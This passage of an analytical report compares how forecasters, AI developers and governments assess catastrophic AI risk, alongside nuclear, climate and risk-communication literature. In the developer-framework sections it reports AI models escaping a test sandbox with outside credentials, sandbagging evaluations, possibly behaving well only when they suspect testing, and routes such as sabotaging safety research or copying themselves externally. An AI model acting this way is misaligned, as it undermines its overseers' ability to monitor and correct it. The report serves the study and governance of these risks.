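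The scoring weakens one argument for the superforecasters' low figures, that AI would improve slowly. It does not test their other main doubt, whether very capable AI would kill people on that scale.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these probabilities at all. In their view, forecasters cannot convince a sceptic by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, because nothing in the past resembles human extinction by AI. They also cannot calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no such theory.

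A good track record of predicting elections does not show skill at predicting AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record may not reveal large overestimates of rare risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure that the first forecaster would score better.

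This figure overstates the difficulty because it applies when the two answer different questions. When they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and by the same rule about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every question is also about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 are enough. FRI could in principle test forecasters on about 1,000 rare events. But skill at predicting rare earthquakes or bank failures might not carry over to AI, so the lack of comparable events is the stronger part of the argument.

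Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who fear catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a higher probability.

Their conclusion is about public policy, especially restrictions on AI development. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that an expert guess of 5 per cent is not enough to do so. They prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. When they republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel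 and values its work, and in the essay they welcome forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a government still has to judge the chance of catastrophe, even if it declines to give a number. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. If preventing a death is worth $1 million, the measure's benefits exceed its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 40,000. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it doubts the measure would work or has another objection.

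In this case the disagreement among forecasters hardly matters, because even the lowest figure in the table, 0.01 per cent by 2030, is high enough to justify the measure. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to be above 0.25 per cent. The expert panel's 0.3 per cent is just above that, and the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent is far below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive or restrictive policies than against cheap ones.

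A reader who commented on the essay argued that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that policies should also work reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high.

Others find the disagreement itself useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as figures to optimise around. It also recommends that decision-makers find out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. FRI's panel already provides some of this information. The fivefold difference between its forecasts for slow and rapid progress comes from an assumption about how capable AI will be by 2030, which people will be able to check.

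Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can see who predicted AI progress well. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and helped to run the 2022 tournament. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find short-range questions whose answers should change people's estimates of the long-range risk. This approach is sensible, but the tournament's scores do not yet support it, because forecasters who were accurate about the next three years did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of the risk over the next eighty. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

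### Adding a forecast to measured frequencies

Suppose an analyst wants a single figure for expected annual deaths from road accidents and AI catastrophes. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. An AI catastrophe, as FRI defines it, would kill at least 800 million. The expert panel's probability of 0.3 per cent, spread over the four and a half years to the end of 2030, therefore adds about 530,000 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' 0.01 per cent, spread over eight years, adds only 10,000. The panel's probability if AI progress is rapid, 1 per cent by 2030, adds 1.8 million.

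The total could therefore be between 1.2 and 3 million a year. Nearly all of that range comes from the choice of forecasters and the assumed speed of AI progress. The published figures are also medians, but a total should be calculated from means, and in the example of the five experts the mean was ten times the median. Spreading the risk evenly over the years is a further distortion, because nobody expects AI catastrophes to recur at a fairly steady rate as road deaths do.

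The Delphi figures are even less suitable for adding. If 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and the other six have a 5 per cent chance, the expected number of catastrophes is 2.1. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 89 per cent. But the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could belong to two of them. The study also warns against reading its results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

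Narrower forecasts fit a common assessment better. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. These figures are still opinions, but they are yearly rates for one defined harm, so an analyst can compare them with the record of natural epidemics. The analyst can also test AI models for the abilities that would make the higher figure apply.

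## How do AI developers and governments treat hazards they cannot quantify?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary too widely to show whether a particular model is safe to release, yet developers have to decide whether to release one several times a year. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mostly decide by asking what the model can do and which safeguards that requires. None of them adds up the chance of catastrophe from all causes and compares the total with a limit. The UK government and the research organisation RAND, which has assessed global catastrophes for the US government, also leave AI out of any numerical total of risk.

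| Who | Hazard | Closest arrangement | What settles whether it is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Separate criterion | Safeguards required at a set level of ability |
| OpenAI | AI that undermines human control | Close to exclusion | No set level of ability |
| Google DeepMind | AI that undermines human control | Separate criterion | Whether the AI could get past oversight |
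| Anthropic | AI that undermines human control | Separate reporting, in words | The company's overall judgement |
| UK government | AI as a long-term risk | Separate reporting, in words | Ministers' judgement |
| RAND | AI catastrophe | Separate reporting, in words | Left to the government |

### Limits on ability and limits on risk

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. A risk threshold, like those reactor regulators use, would instead limit the probability of a given harm.

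*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The paper argues that a model's abilities are a key factor in the risk, since many of them can do good or harm, and that testers can measure abilities much more easily than the risk itself. It still considers a risk threshold more principled, because harm is what people care about.

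An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 per year to the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If 100 people a year would try to start one, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most

0.0001 / 100 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. No experiment could detect so small a change. The company has to pick something it can test, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, and judge that a model without this ability stays within the limit. If only ten people a year would try, the same limit allows an increase of one in 100,000 for each.

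The company still has to guess, but it does so when it sets the threshold rather than when it decides on a release. This is an improvement because the company can guess once, in public, before any particular product is waiting for approval. It also leaves a record of the reasons for the threshold, so others can object if, say, there turn out to be ten times as many would-be attackers as the company assumed.

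Most companies describe the harm they want to prevent but don't say what probability of it they would tolerate, so outsiders can't check whether the capability threshold is in the right place. Like a seismic margin assessment, a capability threshold leaves out part of the risk. Two models with the same ability pose different risks if one has ten times as many users or much weaker safeguards.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and would give these thresholds a more direct role if estimates of AI risk became more reliable.

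### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development.

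OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, and either sudden or impossible to undo. AI must add something new to the danger, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI capability that would cause the harm.

OpenAI puts hazards that fail at least one test but still worry it into "research" categories. These include a model working for long periods without direction, copying itself and surviving on its own, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). OpenAI says it will study these abilities and work on ways to measure them, but it sets no level of ability at which a model must have safeguards.

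The measurement test leaves loss of control, the hazard that analysts understand least, with the weakest rule, because most of the research categories contribute to it. It is still reasonable not to set a threshold that nobody can check, since staff would either ignore it or argue about it before every release. But an AI that is good at sandbagging would make its own ability hard to measure, and the better it became, the longer sandbagging might stay a research category.

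OpenAI does not entirely exclude these hazards. Its framework lists safeguards against a model that works against its developers, and its self-improvement category covers one important route to loss of control. But when decisions are made, a hazard in a research category is in a similar position to the tsunami risk estimated at Fukushima Daiichi. People in the organisation have identified the hazard and are studying it, but nothing obliges anyone to act on what they find.

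### Google DeepMind's test for misalignment

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, treats misuse differently from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. For misuse, the company sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A common risk assessment for all hazards would also use expected harm, but the company attaches no figure to it.

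Google DeepMind addresses misalignment by assessing whether a model with bad aims could act on them undetected, rather than estimating how likely it is to have such aims. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. For this level, the company suggests an automatic monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model at the second level could evade that monitor too.

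This resembles the NRC's option of setting the probability of a shared software failure to 1. It is a good way to treat a hazard with no record, because testers can measure whether a model can deceive a monitor even if nobody can estimate how often it would try to. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must act when it can't rule out the danger.

Google DeepMind called the approach exploratory. The method is incomplete at the second level, for which the company had no established safeguard and described its work as continuing research. A developer whose model fails this test knows that it has a problem, but not what it has promised to do about it. A reactor operator, by contrast, has to fix or shut down a plant that fails a prescribed test.

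### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the new policy is a plan the company can change at any time, whereas the earlier one contained promises that people relied on. He thinks its most important parts are a safety roadmap, required senior approval for big advances, and a published report on overall risk every three to six months.

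Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July. It separately assesses chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. For misalignment, it lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help a later model, or copying itself to outside computers.

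The argument then has much the same shape as an event tree. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers whether it exists, whether it would lead to catastrophic harm, and whether people would stop the harm in time:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would it cause catastrophic harm? | Would people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
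| Unknown, severe, only in some situations | One rating for both steps: expected harm is low | | Likely |

A reactor analyst would multiply along each row. Anthropic can't, because the steps have words where a PRA has numbers. Suppose, for the middle row, that "very unlikely" means 1 to 5 per cent, that people would fail to stop the harm 30 to 45 per cent of the time, and that the step without a rating could be anything from 1 to 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they are compatible with the words. The chance of catastrophe is then between

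0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00003 and 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.011,

or from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 90. Someone could call either end of that range "low", though for a harm this large the difference matters a great deal.

The steps also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks the company relies on. Several later claims rest on the reasoning that a certain kind of misbehaviour is probably absent because nobody has seen it. If the first claim is wrong, that reasoning fails in all three rows at once, and the monitoring that is supposed to stop the harm also becomes less reliable.

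Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its listed limitations include that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also claims separately that its eight routes are sufficient, which addresses the problem of missing scenarios, but the main support for this claim is that staff tried hard to think of others.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and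 they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

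The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. The risk may stay low as models improve if safeguards are what keep it low, but if the models just aren't capable enough yet to cause a catastrophe, the rating will become outdated, since Anthropic is working to make them more capable. A method that can't detect a higher risk would keep producing the same low rating after the risk had risen.

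Anthropic's test results show that its misalignment risk rating is only loosely tied to measurements. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low for all three.

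There are good reasons not to change a rating because of one test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of the improvement may come from the model behaving well because it thinks it is being watched. But if a twelvefold drop does not lower the rating, readers would like to know how large a rise would increase it.

In February 2026 Anthropic described the overall risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible. It has changed the rating once since then, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty, after the company learned of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Raising the rating for this reason is sensible, and it matches the example plant, where greater uncertainty alone raised the third hazard's mean. In that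 example, however, the regulator could see that the plant had exceeded its limit. Anthropic has not said which rating would make it stop, so nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" is still acceptable.

A track that relies on words can still be examined. Jurkovic and colleagues could accept the report's conclusion, reject much of its argument and say which parts were weak, and a made-up probability would not have helped them do so. But they could not show that the report had failed, because there was no test it had to pass.

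### Thresholds close to the line

Anthropic's other two assessments do have thresholds, but both became hard to apply once models got close to them. For weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

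It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 after an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research tasks, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that graders estimated people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have changed it. He says such decisions come down to "vibes", and doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

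His question is fair, because a capability threshold stated in words, such as the ability to replace rare experts, lets the developer decide what counts as passing after it has seen the scores. The Yucca Mountain committee wanted the intrusion scenario fixed in advance to prevent this kind of after-the-fact decision.

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for automated AI research, which it would cross if AI doubled the pace of progress compared with the period before AI helped. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk in this area was very low. In November, METR reviewed the August report with access to much more internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated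 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

According to Mowshowitz, METR separately estimated the speed-up from newer models at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He criticised Anthropic for not treating the threshold as crossed when it released Mythos 5.2. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

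A regulator faces the same problem with an estimate of 1.9 against a limit of 2 as with a plant total of 100.3 against a limit of 100. Quantifying an ability therefore doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty for a developer. In this case, though, outsiders could use the number to point out that the company was close to the limit, and the company responded.

A threshold also protects people only if the safeguards tied to it are running. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not cover conversations by Anthropic's contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. A capability test would never have found this gap, because it tests the model rather than how the company runs it.

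### What the EU Code asks for

Two sets of rules now apply to these frameworks. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the Act.

The Code rules out exclusion for four hazards. Every signatory has to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, the company has to:

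1. Build a risk model, with scenarios for how the harm could come about.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance.

The second step requires a judgement about probability, but not a PRA, because the Code allows the estimate to be in words. A company may report a range of percentages and a range of losses in euros, or it may report that the probability is "unlikely" and the impact "high".

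The Code requires companies to use methods that are at least "state of the art" for both modelling and estimation. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define "state of the art" and that specialists haven't agreed on which methods qualify. A company that uses SaferAI's simulations and one that writes a few paragraphs of argument could both claim to comply, at least until the European Commission objects.

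In the third step, the company sets risk tiers, which it must define by what the model can do. It may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so the company has to say in advance what would count as worse. This would answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint if companies defined the tiers precisely enough.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for changes in how people use the model. This is the same idea as NASA's margin for unknown hazards, but an AI developer has no flight record to base its size on. The developer must judge whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is too. The Code gives no method for combining the four hazards into an overall risk, and if three of the four estimates are in words, they can't be combined arithmetically. In practice, a developer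 will probably call the overall risk acceptable when each separate risk is. The total can then be too high, as it can at a plant with ten hazards that are each just below the limit.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more exact about harm and vaguer about likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

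- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the law specifies a scenario and a consequence but no probability. It doesn't establish whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths is material, or whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths is, although the second has 200 times the expected deaths.

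Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and apply thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send summaries to the state about the models they use internally. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds. Because a developer can comply by following a loose threshold but breaks the law if it ignores a strict one, cautious companies have a reason to promise less.

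California legislators had a practical reason to leave a probability out of the law. Any figure would have needed a method for testing it, and courts would have had to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. Aircraft software has a separate criterion for the same reason, but aviation regulators prescribe what developers must do at each assurance level, while California lets AI developers write both the levels and the tasks.

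### The UK's matrix and its list of chronic risks

National governments have to compare AI with floods, epidemics and terrorism because they all draw on the same emergency services and budgets. The UK's National Risk Register places 89 acute risks (sudden events that need an emergency response) on one matrix. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Deaths are one of several harms included in the impact score.

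| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 |

The UK assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks. Officials score attacks by weighing the attackers' intent and ability against the target's vulnerability. The UK therefore puts terrorism on the same scale as other hazards, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought it had no basis for doing. This is easier with wide bands because officials only have to choose among five. Koessler and Schuett, who strongly recommend risk matrices to AI companies, also describe a version that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at stake. That version would suit a hazard whose likelihood nobody can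 place in a band.

The matrix is much less useful for the very worst events because its outer bands are open-ended. An event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 20 million both score 5 for deaths, and chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million both score 1 for likelihood. In the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, the expert panel's 0.3 per cent would score 2 and the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent would score 1. The hazard is easy to place on the matrix, but the one-point difference in score conceals most of the thirtyfold disagreement between the two groups.

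The government does not place AI itself on the matrix. It treats AI as a chronic risk, one that weakens security, the economy or society over a long period. Officials used to assess chronic and acute risks in the same classified assessment, but they moved chronic risks into a separate process. In July 2025 the government published an analysis of 26 chronic risks, which describes what drives each risk and how it could interact with others but does not score it on the matrix.

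The government based this split on how quickly a risk unfolds, not how well anyone understands it. That works well for AI's effects on jobs or public trust, where a scenario with a start date would be artificial, but badly for loss of control or an epidemic started with AI's help, since either could be sudden. The matrix includes pandemics, so it at least partly covers the epidemic. It has no similar entry for loss of control, so an official who plans from the matrix alone would find nothing about that risk.

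### RAND's six hazards

The US Congress asked for something closer to a common assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It wanted expert estimates of the cumulative risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years and, where feasible and credible, separate estimates of the likelihood and consequences of each major threat. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND did the analysis for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

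The evidence for these six hazards differs widely. Asteroid impacts and eruptions leave physical records, so scientists can estimate a frequency for each, with a range. Pandemics have a historical record, but it is little help in assessing engineered viruses. Climate scientists have physical models, but these disagree most about the extreme outcomes. There has never been a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. For AI, the RAND team described how a catastrophe could happen and what would make it more or less likely, but gave no frequency comparable to the one for asteroids.

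The team also treated AI largely as something that makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. AI could help someone design a virus, for example, or lead a government to misread a warning of nuclear attack. If AI had its own row, the total across rows would therefore count some disasters twice, but without that row it would omit disasters that AI might cause by itself. Reactor analysts resolve such overlaps by assigning each accident sequence to one model, but nobody has made that division for AI.

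Willis and colleagues found that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, because of the four hazards that human activity drives. They didn't need to estimate the total risk to reach this conclusion, because if two hazards stay level and the other four rise, the total rises whatever the size of each. This is a careful use of poor data, and it gives Congress a reason to spend more on those four hazards. But an official dividing money between tracking asteroids and testing AI models would still have a frequency for asteroid impacts and only a description of the risk from AI.

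## How should the uncertainty be reported to those who decide?

Officials who receive a description of a risk instead of a figure depend on how well it is written. A regulator who receives a mean total of 100.3 for the example plant also needs to know the estimates behind it and how uncertain they are. Climate scientists and psychologists have studied how readers use and misread such reports, and some common ways of writing them work badly.

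### Two projections of sea level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had to report a quantity that scientists understand only in part. They can model how seawater expands as it warms and how mountain glaciers melt, but they disagree about how fast the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland could break up. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2021) therefore gave two projections for a world with very high emissions. The figures are metres of global sea-level rise above the 1995–2014 average:

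| Projection | 2100, median | 2100, range | 2150, median | 2150, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium confidence | 0.77 | 0.63 to 1.01 | 1.32 | 0.98 to 1.88 |
| Low confidence | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.60 | 1.98 | 0.98 to 4.82 |

The first row covers only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. The IPCC calls the range in that row "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The second row also includes poorly understood ice-sheet processes, and the IPCC gave the range in that row no formal probability.

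Both ranges come from probability boxes, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. For the first row, the IPCC combined probability curves from two large comparisons of ice-sheet models. For the second, it added a curve from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and another from a structured survey of experts. The bottom of each range is the lowest 17th percentile of any curve, and the top is the highest 83rd percentile. The two added curves raise the top by 59 centimetres in 2100 and leave the bottom unchanged.

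The IPCC reports its low-confidence sea-level projection separately from the likely ranges. Its summary for governments shows both on the same chart, with the likely ranges as shaded bands and the low-confidence projection as one dashed curve. The text adds that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out". A chart in the full report shows the low-confidence ranges in lighter shading.

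Two details of the summary chart could mislead a planner. The dashed curve is labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", but the IPCC's definition of that phrase also covers outcomes whose probability is not well known. The curve also follows an 83rd percentile rather than a worst case, so even the expert survey that produced the 1.60 metres implies a 17 per cent chance of a larger rise.

### What planners did with the warnings

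The IPCC chose this format after an earlier warning had gone largely unnoticed. Its 2013 Fifth Assessment Report gave a single likely range and a one-sentence warning, repeated under the tables, that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues, many of whom wrote the 2021 chapter, looked at five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. Four of the five tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as a reason.

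The IPCC gave the likely range itself a probability of about two thirds, which leaves roughly a 1 in 6 chance of a rise above the top. Four of the five assessments misread it as a 90 per cent range, which would leave only a 1 in 20 chance. The IPCC had derived the range from the 5th to 95th percentiles of its models, then lowered the stated probability to allow for flaws in them, and it explained this step in a footnote.

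US states tried other formats in the meantime. Maryland put its better-supported projections in a table and the higher ones in the text below. An early draft had tables for both, but the authors worried that readers would trust them equally. California put an extreme scenario in the same table as its probabilities. New Jersey merged everything into one set of ranges, using conventional projections for the lower ends and expert judgement for the upper ones. This format keeps planners from overlooking the ice sheets but doesn't show how much of the range depends on them.

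Official users of the 2021 figures have treated the low-confidence projection in different ways. The chart in the European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level* leaves it out. The New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *Interim guidance on the use of new sea level rise projections* (2022) gives medium-confidence projections in a table for national use. The Hong Kong Observatory shows the low-confidence range as a grey bar beside the coloured ones. According to *Sea Level Projections From the IPCC 6th Assessment Report*, US government planning scenarios run from 0.3 to 2.0 metres by 2100, and the top one represents a very pessimistic case. Charts published online don't show what was built.

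Hirschfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections for coastal adaptation*, surveyed 253 coastal practitioners in 49 countries and found that 72 per cent used projections of sea-level rise. Among places with data in a standard form, 53 per cent planned on a single projection and only 13 per cent considered a low-probability, high-end scenario. The question was about high-end scenarios in general, so the survey doesn't test the IPCC's new format, but the results suggest that planners can easily leave out a second figure.

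One remedy is to report a single range that includes the uncertainty about the ice sheets. Horton and Grandey argue that the likely range may understate the extremes and that planners also need a "very likely" range, which the IPCC declined to give. Their own very likely range is 0.5 to 1.9 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions. A single range is easier to use than two projections, but someone must decide how much weight to give the disputed ice-sheet models, a judgement the IPCC refused to make.

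Another remedy is to attach each figure to a kind of decision. California's 2018 guidance told planners to use the 83rd percentile where they could tolerate some risk and the extreme scenario where they could tolerate almost none. The IPCC now gives similar advice. A beach car park can flood occasionally, but a power station needs protection against a sea-level rise well above the likely range. I find no better way in this literature to keep the second figure from being ignored, though Kopp and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the new format works.

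### What "very likely" means to a reader

Many reports avoid choosing a number by describing probability in words. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how readers understand these words. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers could consult the IPCC's definitions, in which "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. Others saw the numerical range inside the sentence.

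People's interpretations of the IPCC's probability terms varied widely and tended towards the middle of the scale. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, and their views on climate change influenced their interpretations. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions, and to one another, than providing a separate table of definitions did. Budescu's group later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

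So a company that calls one step of a safety argument "very unlikely" and another "likely" has not told its readers how probable it thinks each step is, even if its own staff agree on what the words mean. Such words are also too coarse for catastrophic hazards. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent, so it applies both to the plant's third hazard, at 1 in a million per year, and to a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

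### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often fear that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

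| | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number, out of 7 | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers, out of 7 | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague statement lowered trust in the number by a full point. The small drop with the range could have been chance, but when van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, they found a slight loss of trust in numbers with ranges and a loss more than three times as large with vague statements. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures.

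The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a subject that divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. In the fifth, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who read "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain but trusted it just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) followed this up during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. A range again lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in its source.

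These results are good evidence against hiding a range from the public. They are weaker evidence about the third hazard, because its range is much wider than any in the experiments. Its 90 per cent range spans a factor of 10,000, from 0.01 to 100 in a million per year, while the widest range in the experiments spanned a factor of about 13, from 17,000 to 215,000.

In the second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and readers found the number no more or less uncertain. They noticed that there was a range but, without further context, apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide. An analyst who prints "0.01 to 100" therefore can't assume that readers will see what it implies, and has to say whether the decision changes between the two ends.

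### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

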